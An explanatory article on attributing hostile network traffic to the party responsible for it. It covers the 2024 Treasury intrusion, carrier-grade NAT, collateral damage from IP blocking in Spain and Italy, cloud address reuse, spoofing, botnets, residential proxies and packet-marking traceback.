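# Attributing Hostile Conduct to the System Responsible for It

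## What a defense must know before it responds

In computer security, attribution means establishing which machine, person or organization is responsible for conduct that a defender has observed. Many defenses are behavior-triggered, meaning that the conduct itself sets off the response and the defender need not know who is responsible for it. For example, a login page locks out an address after too many wrong passwords, and a network filter drops traffic that resembles a known attack.

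A response must have a target, and it usually targets the visible source, meaning the address, machine or account from which the defender sees the conduct arrive. That source often belongs to someone other than the responsible party, the person or organization that controls the conduct or must answer for it.

### A break-in through rented servers

An FBI agent's affidavit, made public by the Justice Department (2025), describes an intrusion at the US Treasury Department in late 2024. The intruder stole a key to the service a software supplier used to give Treasury staff remote technical support, then used it to reach employees' workstations and some unclassified documents. The traffic came from virtual private servers, which are rented portions of a hosting company's computers that each behave like a separate machine. Treasury could give the FBI the servers' IP addresses, the numbers that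 networks use to deliver data. An IP address identifies a point on a network but may not lead to a person.

Attackers rent servers like these all the time. MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists one hacking group after another that has done so. A response to the Treasury traffic, or to the web domains that the FBI connected with it, could have reached any of these:

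- the hosting company, which owned the computers and which the FBI does not accuse of anything;
- the company's other customers, whose servers may sit on the same physical computer as the intruder's;
- the software supplier, and the Treasury employees who relied on its support;
- the owners of two devices, one in Germany and one in Spain, through which the intruder appears to have registered domains (the agent believes that both owners were themselves victims);
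- Yin Kecheng, the hacker in China whom the FBI holds responsible, and anyone who worked with him;
- whoever ordered the intrusion or bought what came out of it, if anybody did.

The hosting company here looks like an intermediary, a system that carries the conduct but whose owner did not direct it. Not every host fits that description. In an indictment of two other hosting companies, Medialand and ML.Cloud, the Justice Department alleges that they knowingly supplied criminals. A defender may therefore also have to find out whether an intermediary is innocent.

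### What a trigger establishes

A defender learns from a trigger that a certain address presented a certain key and opened certain files. That can be enough to conclude that something hostile is happening. Herbert Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, notes that some behavior is so unlikely to be innocent that investigators presume malice without knowing who is behind it.

Who controlled the conduct is a separate question, which Lin illustrates with an office example. Bill's spreadsheet vanishes, and network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before. Susan denies deleting it. She may be lying or forgetful, someone may have tricked her into deleting the file, or an intruder may have used her computer. The records would look the same in every case. Locking Susan's account would have been the right way to stop the deletions, but it would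 not have shown whether she was responsible for them.

Some common technologies further separate the visible source from the party in control. A proxy is a server that forwards traffic for someone else, so the recipient sees the proxy's address instead of the sender's. A command-and-control server sends an attacker's instructions to computers the attacker already controls, and the victim of the next attack may see only those computers. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Its operator, the party that deploys it and sets its task, tools and permissions, may never have typed the command that the defender observes. Attackers can combine these technologies. MITRE records an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker used a virtual private server both for command and control and to take data out.

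### Three answers to the question of who did it

Lin separates three things people may mean when they attribute an attack: the machine that carried it out, the perpetrator (often a particular person at a keyboard), or the adversary who is ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas. That computer belongs to Karen, who is 84, but George has taken it over from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer who recently complained to him about activity at the San Francisco facility. Karen's computer is the machine the victim can see, and George is the perpetrator. The adversary could plausibly be the gang, Russia, China or even Greece.

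The Treasury case also gives a different answer at each level.

**The machine.** The IP addresses led to the hosting company, whose records tied some of the servers to a customer account opened on September 29, 2024. The FBI found signs of hacking on servers from that account. This is the strongest part of the case, but it covers only some of the servers, and the agent dates the start of the intrusion to about September 2, several weeks before the account existed.

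**The perpetrator.** The FBI reached Yin by tracing payments rather than by following the traffic back to him. The same source of funds had paid for the September account and two older accounts at the same host, and that source led to an account in Yin's name, with an email address and phone number that the FBI had confirmed as his. The last IP address to log in to one of the older accounts on September 29 was also used to open the new account that day. This is good evidence of who rented the servers but weaker evidence of who used them. In a separate case, as The Record reported, prosecutors allege that a Russian named Obrezko helped a state-linked hacking group by supplying it with infrastructure, including a virtual private server. If they are right, the person who procured the server may well not have been among the people who used it to break in. The FBI has more to go on with Yin, since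 it had pursued him for years and a grand jury had already indicted him in 2018 over other intrusions.

**The responsible party.** Here the official accounts thin out. Treasury told Congress on December 30, 2024 that the intruder was a Chinese state-sponsored group. When the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against Yin and eleven others the following March, it alleged that the hackers worked partly at the direction of two Chinese ministries and partly on their own initiative, and that only some of the customers for Yin's stolen data had ties to the Chinese government. It did not name anyone who ordered the Treasury intrusion. (These are allegations, and Yin was at large when the department made them.)

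More forensic work would not necessarily close that last gap, because part of it depends on a legal and political choice rather than on facts. Lin borrows a scale from the policy scholar Jason Healey that runs from states that cannot detect the hackers on their territory, through states that tolerate or encourage them, to states that direct hackers or do the hacking themselves. The choice is how far along this scale a state must be before it counts as responsible.

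Lin warns that the three answers need not be directly connected, so identifying the machine may not identify the person, and identifying the person may not identify the sponsor. The public record of the Treasury case supports him, since officials blamed a state-sponsored group in December and named Yin only in January.

### Matching the response to the answer

What a defender needs to identify depends on the defender's goal. Under Lin's rule, a defender needs to identify the machine to stop the harm, the perpetrator to prosecute, and the responsible party for deterrence. The first category is worth dividing further because some ways of stopping harm require much less knowledge than others.

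| Response | What the defender has to know | In the Treasury case |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a stolen key | That someone is misusing it | The software supplier's key |
| Drop a connection | The visible source | The IP addresses of the rented servers |
| Disable a machine | Which machine carried the conduct | Particular servers at the hosting company |
| Prosecute | The person who acted | Yin, on the FBI's account |
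| Punish or deter whoever is behind it | The responsible party | Yin himself, a customer or a Chinese ministry |

The response on the list that required the least knowledge seems to have ended the intrusion. The FBI dates the last activity to about December 6, when the supplier changed the key, which it could do without knowing anything about the servers or Yin.

A defense must know slightly more before it drops a connection. In Lin's scenario, Tony, who runs the computer in San Francisco, watches his files disappear and wants the machine in Arkansas to stop. At that moment he doesn't care whether Karen is guilty, and he shouldn't. The block keeps one machine away from one system, and Tony can lift it later. But the attacker can move to another machine, and the block may shut out uninvolved people where many subscribers share one public address, as they do under carrier-grade NAT.

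Disabling a machine requires knowing more than its address, because it affects somebody else's property and everything else the machine was doing. The defender has to know which computer, or which rented portion of one, was using the address at the time. A victim who breaks into the suspected machine to shut it down (hack-back) bears the whole risk of picking the wrong one. The FBI had traced four domains to Yin and one numbered hosting account to Zhou Shuai, an alleged associate of his. Instead of breaking in, it used a warrant that required a domain registrar to redirect the domains and a hosting company to suspend the account.

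Punishment requires more knowledge than any other response. Lin argues that the person at the keyboard is the wrong target for deterrence, since an adversary can always hire someone else. This is true of hired hackers, but less so of freelancers who break in first and look for a buyer afterwards, because the perpetrator and the responsible party are then largely the same person. The Justice Department alleges that Yin and Zhou hacked for profit, so it is not obvious that the US government chose the wrong target when it sanctioned Yin personally.

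According to Lin, *prompt* attribution with high confidence is hard, but investigators can often do well given weeks or months. The supplier alerted Treasury on December 8, and the government sanctioned Yin forty days later, on January 17, drawing on years of earlier investigation. A filter that reacts within seconds has only the visible source as evidence. It can reasonably drop a connection on that basis, but it should not trigger any response in the lower half of the table.

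### Attribution as a matter of degree

Officials and scholars used to discuss attribution as a problem that was either solved or unsolved. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally does not. Two years later Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, said that the United States could locate its attackers. Michael Caloyannides, whom Lin quotes, put the pessimistic view most strongly, arguing that computer forensics can be "evidence of nothing" because it cannot show who put the data where the investigator found it.

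*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty, which investigators can do well or badly and which yields judgments of varying strength. It divides the work into a technical level (how the intrusion happened), an operational level (the attack's overall design and the sort of attacker that fits it) and a strategic level (who is responsible and why they did it). Confidence usually falls from the technical level to the strategic. Analysts can establish from log files how an intruder got in, but a motive is a hypothesis they have to test against whatever else they know.

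Caloyannides is right about technical traces taken alone, but investigators can usually combine them with other evidence. Rid and Buchanan's example is Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into US government and university networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and even past overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. They attributed the campaign to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty. In the Treasury case, investigators could similarly add a payment trail, which existed because the intruder had rented the servers. Rid and Buchanan observe that investigators can get registration details and logs for rented machines through the provider, while machines that an attacker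 owns may give clues to a physical location.

In their account, the quality of the judgment depends on the investigators' resources, the time available and how careful the adversary is. They are optimistic about the last, because even skilled attackers make mistakes. But they say that nearly all their examples come from reports that security companies chose to publish, and a company has little reason to publish a case it could not solve. The examples show that strong attribution is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a defender can expect it.

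The graded view fits the Treasury record better than calling the case solved or unsolved. The servers have been identified with near certainty, and Yin's control of the account is well supported, but it is unclear who, if anyone, stood behind him. A magistrate judge needed only probable cause to order the seizure of the domains, whereas a jury would need proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict Yin on the same facts. A defender, however, can only leave the connection up or take it down. Someone therefore has to decide how much confidence each response requires, and Lin starts from the principle that more severe actions require more confidence.

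## Addresses shared by many users or cloud customers

Several users or machines often share one IP address, but many filters block addresses as if each belonged to only one. Internet providers put hundreds or even thousands of subscribers behind a single address, and some hosting companies do the same with their customers' websites. Cloud companies also reassign addresses between customers, so an old block can affect a new customer.

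### How carrier-grade NAT works

IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries that distribute them had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. Its successor, IPv6, has plenty, but networks have been slow to adopt it. Many providers have instead stretched their IPv4 addresses through network address translation (NAT), in which a device at the edge of a network rewrites the addresses on traffic passing through it.

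A home router does this on a small scale. The laptops and phones in a house have private addresses that work only inside the house, and the router puts its own address on whatever they send out. With carrier-grade NAT, the provider adds another translation that covers many households at once:

1. A laptop opens a connection to a website. The connection has a source port, a number that helps the laptop keep its connections apart.
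2. The home router replaces the laptop's address with its own. Under carrier-grade NAT the router's address is also private, often from a range that engineers have reserved for this purpose.
3. The provider's NAT device replaces the router's address with a public one, which it uses for many subscribers. It also chooses a source port that no other subscriber is using to reach that website, and it notes in a table which router has which port.
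4. The website replies to the public address and port. The NAT device looks up the port in its table and sends the reply to the right router, which passes it on to the laptop.

*Multi-User IP Address Detection* (Cloudflare, 2021) compares NAT to the front desk of an office building, where someone sorts the mail for everyone at one street address.

When a website records an attack from a shared address, the address alone could point to any subscriber behind it. Cloudflare explains that four values identify a connection: the source address, the source port, the destination address and the destination port. The destination values belong to the website and are much the same for all its visitors, so only the source port distinguishes one subscriber from another. A website that logs addresses but not ports therefore lacks the information an investigator would need to identify the subscriber.

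The port is also temporary. Once a connection closes, the NAT device can give the same port to another household, so the investigator needs the exact time as well. If the website's clock is a minute off, the port may match the wrong household. Only the provider knows which subscriber had the port at that moment. If it kept no log, or won't share it, the investigator can't identify the subscriber from the port and time. Even a correct match identifies only a subscription, which a family or a whole office may share.

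None of this helps a filter that has to react within seconds. The filter has no access to the provider's log, and blocking the port achieves little because the attacker can open a new connection, which will normally get a different port.

### What Cloudflare measured

In October 2025, Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed reported in *One IP address, many users* how websites treat shared addresses. To find these addresses, they couldn't rely on web requests, which don't show whether they have passed through carrier-grade NAT. They instead collected addresses whose type they could establish in some other way and trained a statistical model to recognize similar ones.

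Some of the labels came from traceroutes, which list the machines that traffic passes through on its way to a destination. The researchers used traceroutes that more than 9,000 RIPE Atlas probes, small measuring devices hosted by volunteers, ran to their own public addresses. If the traffic passed through a second private address after leaving the home router, the provider was probably translating addresses too. Other labels came from public records in which network operators describe their own addresses. Giotsas and Fayed searched the names attached to every IPv4 address for terms such as "cgnat". Because those records can be out of date, the researchers then checked customer and market reports to confirm that the provider used carrier-grade NAT.

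The researchers also needed examples of virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies. A VPN sends its customers' traffic out through the VPN company's addresses, so it also puts many people behind one address, but its customers have chosen this. The researchers took some of these addresses from public directories. They found others by subscribing to several VPNs and connecting to their own web page to see which address the connection came from. The slides for a July 2025 talk, *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing* by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, report totals of 215,770 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 addresses that belonged to single subscribers.

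The model relies mainly on the diversity of an address's traffic. A rented server that scans the internet may send a huge number of requests, but they all look alike. Several hundred households sharing an address use many kinds of browser, visit unrelated sites and sit at varying distances from the NAT device, so the timing of their connections varies too. The model also uses the spread of source ports and the number of requests. All of these measurements come from a 1 percent sample of Cloudflare's traffic.

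These signs separate shared addresses from unshared ones, but a busy VPN address can look much like carrier-grade NAT. To tell them apart, the model also uses data on each address's neighbors, the block of 256 addresses that begin with the same 24 bits, and this was its most useful evidence. Providers usually assign carrier-grade NAT in large blocks, so the neighbors behave alike, while VPN addresses are more scattered.

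The model correctly classified 98 percent of test addresses, all from blocks it had not trained on. But the researchers had labeled the test and training addresses by the same methods, so the figure mostly shows how well the model reproduces those methods. Operators that write "cgnat" in their public records may also not be typical of those that leave their addresses unlabeled. The 96 percent that Giotsas and colleagues report on separate data, from a mobile provider and a set of proxies, is better evidence. Most of the model's errors were VPNs or proxies that it classified as carrier-grade NAT because ordinary broadband customers had neighboring addresses. Residential proxies, which send traffic through people's home connections, would probably cause similar errors.

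Giotsas and Fayed then found that Cloudflare's customers, the website owners, rate-limited carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often as other addresses. Rate limits slow or refuse traffic above a certain volume.

Traffic from carrier-grade NAT addresses doesn't seem to have been more hostile. Cloudflare, which scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, labeled 4.8 percent of requests as bots at the median carrier-grade NAT address and 4.7 percent at the median address elsewhere. The average was lower for carrier-grade NAT, at 7 percent against 13.1 percent, because some unshared addresses send only bot traffic, while most carrier-grade NAT addresses stay below 15 percent. This evidence is indirect because bot scores measure automation rather than hostility. Search engine crawlers are also bots, and some attacks, such as guessing passwords, can be done by hand. Still,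 the scores give no reason to think that people behind carrier-grade NAT deserve three times as many limits.

Volume is the more likely explanation. Carrier-grade NAT addresses generate about 16 times as many requests as unshared ones, according to Giotsas and colleagues, and a rate limit usually counts requests per address. Because the share of requests that come from bots is similar, the much larger total also includes more bot requests. A website owner may therefore be right that many bot requests come from one of these addresses, but it would be a mistake to attribute them all to one visitor. Cloudflare announced in 2021 that it would cautiously raise its rate limits for shared addresses, but Giotsas and Fayed still found the gap later.

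Carrier-grade NAT accounts for a larger share of a country's addresses in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia than elsewhere. More people also seem to share each address in Africa. This is largely because the biggest blocks of IPv4 addresses went to North American and European organizations decades ago, before most people elsewhere were online. Giotsas and Fayed conclude that penalties on addresses hurt developing regions most. This is a reasonable inference from where the shared addresses are, but they don't report rate limits by country. Address scarcity also doesn't fully explain the use of carrier-grade NAT, because many of the networks where they detected it have more addresses than users.

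### An example with 500 users and one attacker

Suppose 500 people share an address, one of them is guessing passwords at an online shop, and the shop blocks the address for an hour. At most 499 uninvolved people lose access, and most of them won't notice because they weren't going to visit. If 2 percent would have used the shop in that hour, the block turns away about 10 people. If the target is instead a messaging service that 40 percent of them use every hour, the same block turns away about 200.

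How accurate the block looks depends on whether the shop counts requests or people. Suppose the attacker would have made 6,000 guesses during the hour, and each of the 10 shoppers would have made 20 requests. Then 97 percent of the 6,200 requests the shop refuses are hostile, but 10 of the 11 people it refuses are innocent. A shop that checks its filter by counting requests will think it is accurate and won't find out about the shoppers unless they complain. They may not know what to complain about, since people behind carrier-grade NAT are generally unaware of it.

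The hour-long block also hinders the attacker less than it seems to. A deliberate attacker will probably notice the block and look for another connection. If that takes five minutes, the other 55 minutes affect only the shoppers, and a five-minute block would have worked just as well against this attacker. Protecting customers' passwords may still justify losing ten visits, but the shop can't make that judgment if it thinks the block loses none.

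### One address, many websites

Websites can share an address too. A hosting company can run many customers' websites on one machine and tell them apart by the name the visitor's browser requests. A reverse proxy, a server that receives traffic for other people's websites, can do this for thousands of sites. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) describes cloud platforms where customers' programs share the public address of the machine they run on, with NAT and port numbers to keep them apart. The victim of an attack from such an address has to ask the platform which customer was responsible, much as the victim of an attack from a home connection has to ask the internet provider.

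Spain shows what can happen when somebody blocks these addresses anyway. In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona instructed Spanish internet providers to block addresses associated with unauthorized streams of LALIGA, the country's top football league. Reports of blocks during matches began in February 2025. The blocks returned with the new season in 2026, according to Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*

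The most detailed measurements are in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, published in June 2026 by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI). OONI is a nonprofit that measures internet censorship through an app that volunteers run on their own connections. It mainly counted an address as blocked if more than 90 percent of attempts to reach it from a Spanish network failed within a given hour, while fewer than 1 percent failed from a control point in Frankfurt. It then looked up 9.2 million popular domains to see which led to the blocked addresses.

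Between January and June 2026 OONI found 554,507 affected domains, or about 6 percent of those it had looked up. During most matches, blocking just 4 to 20 addresses within an hour affected more than 400,000 domains. The damage depended heavily on how the hosting company assigns addresses:

| Network | Domains affected | Addresses affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 501,305 | 2,218 |
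| Squarespace | 18,592 | 1 |
| Amazon (main network) | 11,647 | 4,286 |

Cloudflare and Squarespace act as reverse proxies, while Amazon mostly gives customers addresses of their own. The sites affected during a football match included those of several national branches of Amnesty International, the Australian Senate and a court in Bergamo, as well as Australia's register for people who want to bar themselves from gambling.

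OONI's total includes the pirate sites that LALIGA was after, and it counts domains, many of which few people in Spain would have tried to visit. OONI began its domain lookups only in May, so for the earlier months it assumes that sites had not moved. It reports 7,441 affected addresses, but 7,334 of them appeared on a single provider, Digi Mobil, where someone was intercepting connections with a false security certificate. Those addresses led to only 10,759 domains, so the domain total hardly depends on them. Cloudflare, which is in open conflict with LALIGA, paid for part of the work, though OONI says it did the research independently. But OONI could detect only blocks that its volunteers happened to test, and it believes it has undercounted.

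LALIGA rejects the criticism. In an October 2025 press release, *The Committee on Economic Affairs, Trade and Digital Transformation...*, the league calls the blocks proportional, targeted and limited to matches. It says it verifies each illegal stream before blocking it and had received no legal complaints. By the league's estimate, piracy costs the sports industry €600–700 million a year, and 38 percent of the piracy of its matches ran through Cloudflare as of May 2025. It accuses Cloudflare of ignoring its notices and of using legitimate websites as a "digital shield" for pirates. According to AP's *La Liga española enfrenta a Cloudflare por piratería...* (2026), Cloudflare denies wrongdoing and calls the blocking indiscriminate.

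After OONI published its results, LALIGA replied that they show sites were blocked during matches but not that the league was responsible, according to Mediasat's *Антипіратські ініціативи Ла Ліги заблокували понад 500 тисяч легальних сайтів* (2026). OONI did measure only the failures and their timing, not the orders behind them. But on several networks the failures began shortly before kick-off and ended shortly after the final whistle, week after week, while a court order authorized blocks of this kind, so it's hard to think of another plausible cause.

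The league's complaint about Cloudflare is more serious. If a reverse proxy puts pirates and legitimate businesses behind one address and won't remove the pirates, an outsider can't block the pirates without also blocking the businesses. The host can, because it knows which customer is streaming. LALIGA says it works with other companies, including Akamai and Vercel, to shut down streams directly during matches and avoid address blocks. But even if Cloudflare is as uncooperative as LALIGA claims, that makes Cloudflare responsible, not the Australian Senate. A 2023 discussion paper from the European Union's intellectual property office, which OONI summarizes, recommended exempting address ranges known to contain shared hosting and ending blocks when the event ends. In Spain the blocks generally ended with the match, but they plainly affected shared hosting.

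To some site owners, the block also looked like an accusation. Que.es' *Tebas ha perdido, pero los bloqueos de LaLiga han costado casi 2 millones...* (2026) describes Álvaro Lozano, a software engineer who built an event's sign-up form with a service that runs on Cloudflare. On the afternoon of the launch, potential customers saw an anti-piracy notice instead of the form, which he felt made him look like a criminal. A group of affected owners puts their combined losses at €1,825,762, based on the owners' own estimates, and says it has verified about €1.3 million by its own methods. Other owners may not know they were affected, so we can't conclude much from the absence of legal complaints in 2025.

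### Addresses that change hands

When a cloud customer shuts down a server, its address usually goes back into the provider's pool for another customer. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research which found that Amazon picks addresses from its pool more or less at random and can reissue one after only 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore rent a server, attack a website and give up the address. If the website blocked that address for an hour, another customer could receive it after 30 minutes and be blocked for the rest of the hour.

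Many blocks last much longer than an hour. If websites block an address because one customer used it to send spam, the next customer to receive that address is blocked too. Pauley and colleagues note that cloud companies routinely pay services to clean up the reputation of their addresses.

A company may also set its firewall to admit a business partner's cloud server by address, then forget to remove the rule after the partner gives the server up. Whoever gets the address next can get through the firewall. Pauley and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed this attack, which would be very difficult because the attacker has to be randomly assigned the right address and then work out which service trusts it. Still, for an investigator, traffic from a partner's old address is not good evidence that the partner sent it.

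Traffic in the other direction reaches the wrong customer much more easily. For an earlier study, *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), Pauley's group rented more than 3 million servers in one Amazon region over 101 days, starting in March 2021. The servers received 1.5 million different addresses, or 56 percent of the region's available pool. The researchers recorded the incoming traffic, which included more than 5 million messages from cloud services, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions, locations and personal details. They also found 5,446 domains that someone in their position could have exploited, 23 of them among the thousand most popular on the internet. These results come from one region of one provider, and Amazon planned countermeasures, so the problem may since have become smaller. They do show that a single party can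 use more than a million addresses in a few months, and each of those addresses might be blocked when the next customer receives it.

Pauley and colleagues (2025) propose a way to hand out addresses that makes it harder for an attacker to collect many of them, even with many accounts. In simulations, it reduced attackers' success by 83.8 percent compared with the methods cloud companies use now. Attackers would spoil addresses for other people more slowly, but a defender would still have to ask the cloud company who held an address at the time of an attack.

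Italy's Piracy Shield system blocks addresses that have carried pirated live events, and the blocks almost never expire. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) explains that they remain while hosting companies give the same addresses to new customers. In June 2025 the system was blocking 10,918 addresses and 18,849 domains. Prado, reporting the same research, counts 6,712 other domains that these blocks cut off completely and 402 that they cut off in part. The researchers checked these domains one by one and confirmed more than 500 working websites that had nothing to do with streaming. A pirate can get around a block by moving to another address, but the next customer to rent the old one may not know it is blocked.

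## Relays, hijacked machines and forged source addresses

An attacker can make hostile traffic appear to come from somebody else in four main ways. They can forge the address, get another person's server to answer a forged request, break into a machine and use its address, or rent someone's home connection from a company that sells access to it. The owner of a forged address plays no part in the attack, and the traffic never passes through their equipment, whereas the owner of a rented connection may have agreed to let the company sell access.

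### Forged addresses and reflected traffic

Data crosses the internet in packets, small pieces that each carry a source address and a destination address. Routers, the machines that pass packets between networks, need only the destination address to deliver them. The sending computer fills in the source address and can enter a false one, which is called spoofing.

In *Techniques for Cyber Attack Attribution*, a 2003 survey for the US Defense Department, Wheeler and Larsen call it trivial to forge a source address under UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection. Forgery is harder under TCP, which remote logins commonly use, because the receiving computer replies to the forged address with a number that the sender has to use from then on. An attacker who can't see the reply has to guess the number.

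The source address of a password attempt is better evidence than the source address of a flood, a mass of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. Someone who tries a password over TCP can almost certainly receive traffic at that address, though they may have hijacked or rented it. A flood works without replies, so every source address in it could be forged.

Automatic blocking makes forging source addresses more useful to an attacker. If a shop's filter blocks the source address of any flood of packets, an attacker can send a flood that carries a customer's address, and the filter will shut out the customer. The block doesn't stop the attacker, who can put a different address on the next packets.

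In a reflection attack, the attacker sends a request to a third party's server with the victim's address forged as the source, so the server sends its answer to the victim. With enough servers and requests, the answers flood the victim. Attackers have used domain name system (DNS) servers, which look up the numerical address for a website's name.

The traffic does come from the server address that the victim sees, but the server's owner was only running a service that answers requests. Blocking the server stops its part of the flood, along with any answers the victim wanted from it. The server's log doesn't identify the attacker either, because the forged requests carry the victim's address.

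Internet providers can stop much address forgery through ingress filtering, which drops packets that leave a customer's network with a source address that doesn't belong there. Savage, Wetherall and colleagues thought, in *Network Support for IP Traceback* (2001), that perhaps most providers did not filter, partly because of the administrative work and the load on routers. Filtering also largely benefits other companies' customers, so a provider has little reason to pay for it. Even if every provider filtered, a sender could forge the address of a neighbor on the same network, but the victim would know which network to ask.

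### Machines that attackers have broken into

An attacker who breaks into a machine can send traffic from its real address, so the traffic passes ingress filters and works over TCP. A botnet is a group of such machines controlled by one party. Wheeler and Larsen call a machine that forwards traffic immediately a stepping stone, and one that processes the traffic or waits before acting a zombie. A zombie can begin an attack long after the attacker has disconnected, so checking who was connected to it when the attack began may not identify the attacker.

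State-linked hackers now use large networks of this kind. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from nine other countries published NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026). They believe that most hacking groups linked to China have moved away from obtaining their own servers and toward networks that others build for them, mainly out of home and small-office routers. Traffic usually takes this route:

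1. The attacker connects to an entry node, typically a rented virtual private server.
2. The entry node forwards the traffic through several compromised devices.
3. The traffic leaves through an exit node, usually in the same region as the target.

The target sees only the exit node, the last machine in the relay chain. A company in Ohio might see a login from a router in Ohio, which looks like an employee working from home. Blocking foreign addresses wouldn't stop the login, and the address would lead an investigator to a household that probably doesn't know its router has been hijacked.

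One of these networks, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024, including routers, web cameras, video recorders and storage drives. A Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, ran it. The FBI also holds the company responsible for intrusions by a group called Flax Typhoon. Another group, Volt Typhoon, used the KV Botnet, which consisted mainly of old Cisco and NetGear routers that no longer received security updates and whose owners had been careless at most.

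In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted the US part of a network of home and small-office routers compromised by Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence. A court had allowed the department to send commands to the routers. According to Reuters, the hackers targeted thousands of routers worldwide, picked out users who interested them and captured their unencrypted traffic. Anyone who retaliated against one of these routers would have been attacking another of the hackers' victims.

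Recognizing the network doesn't necessarily identify the hackers. The NCSC advisory warns that several groups may share one network, and that some networks also have legitimate customers. Devices join and leave constantly, so a fixed list of bad addresses soon misses new nodes and may keep blocking a household that has replaced its router.

### Home connections for rent

A residential proxy company passes each customer's request through its own servers to a device in someone's home, which forwards it to the website. Tech Times' *Botnet Takedown Dismantled 200 Servers* (2026) describes one such service, Asocks, which charged $5 to $15 a month per proxy.

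Attackers pay for home IP addresses because filters tend to let their traffic through. The Dutch cyber security centre, quoted in Tech Times, points out that these addresses belong to ordinary people who "may just as well be an employee or a customer." A defender who blocks them will therefore shut out some real employees and customers. If a household is behind carrier-grade NAT, the block also affects other households that share its address.

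Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, lists some of the products that contain proxy software, among them streaming boxes, phone apps, browser extensions, pirated games and digital picture frames. The owner's part in this varies a great deal:

- Some people accept it without realizing when they install a free app, because the permission is deep in the terms of service, as HotHardware's *17 Million Devices Just Got Rescued From A Massive Global Botnet* notes.
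- IPIDEA, one of the largest networks, enrolled phones and computers through code embedded in apps, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks*.
- NetNut drew on at least two million devices that malicious software had compromised "with little or no consent", as the security journalist Brian Krebs (2026), in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, reports.
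- Buyers of some TV boxes had no chance to refuse. Google concluded that the manufacturer had arranged for the malware itself, according to Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*.

Google, the FBI and the Dutch police disrupted several of these networks in 2026:

| Network | Devices | Disrupted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIDEA | Millions | January | Paganini |
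| Asocks | At least 17 million | May | Tech Times |
| NetNut (the Popa botnet) | At least 2 million | July | Krebs |
| XCPE (mostly TV boxes) | More than 1.3 million | November | Krebs |

These figures can't be added together, because one device may belong to several networks. The XCPE malware downloaded software from several proxy companies, including NetNut. Jacobs reports in *The FBI and Google just took down a botnet* that Google also believes many well-known proxy brands resell NetNut's connections. Asocks advertised only about 7 million addresses. Some of its 17 million devices may have been offline or shared an address, or the advertisement may have been wrong.

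Sharing also makes an address weaker evidence of who attacked. In seven days in January 2026, Google saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks use IPIDEA's exit addresses, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. If two attacks come from the same IPIDEA exit address in the same week, the match is close to worthless as evidence of a common attacker, though an investigator might normally suspect one from such a match.

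A household that has only lent its connection to a proxy service can later have its devices hijacked too. Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy companies, found that the operators of the Kimwolf botnet had used a flaw in residential proxy services to reach other devices inside people's homes. Krebs writes that the operators infected millions of TV boxes almost overnight and used them for record-breaking floods of traffic. A website could then receive a proxy customer's requests and part of a Kimwolf flood from the same home, with a different party responsible for each.

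It may also be unclear whether the proxy company is an innocent intermediary. NetNut's owner, the Nasdaq-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies, has described its platform as consensual bandwidth sharing, but Jacobs reports that independent reviewers found no clear notice or meaningful consent. After the FBI seized its domains, Alarum promised to cooperate and to help hold accountable those responsible for any misuse.

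### Tracing a flood by marking packets

Engineers used to trace floods of traffic with forged source addresses by hand. The victim described the traffic to its internet provider, often by telephone, and an engineer there checked which link it was arriving on. If the link led to another provider, that provider had to repeat the process. Tracing worked only while the flood continued, and any provider along the way could refuse to help.

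Savage and colleagues proposed a method, first presented in 2000, that would let the victim reconstruct the path alone, even after the attack had ended. Each packet would have room for two router addresses, called start and end, and a number called distance. Every router on the path follows this rule:

1. With probability p, write your own address in the start field and set the distance to 0.
2. Otherwise, if the distance is 0, write your own address in the end field.
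3. If you did not write a new start address, add 1 to the distance.

Suppose packets travel through routers A, B and C before reaching the victim. A marks one of them, and B and C do not. A writes its address as the start of a link, with a distance of 0. B reads the 0, writes its own address as the end of the link and raises the distance to 1. C raises it to 2. The victim then knows that A connects to B and that A is two steps beyond the last router. A packet that B marks shows the link from B to C, with a distance of 1, and one that C marks arrives with C's address and a distance of 0. The victim can reconstruct the whole path from these three packets.

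The attacker can write false marks before sending a packet, but each of the three routers will either replace the mark or add 1 to its distance. Any false mark that reaches the victim therefore has a distance of at least 3, so the attacker can invent routers beyond A but not between A and the victim.

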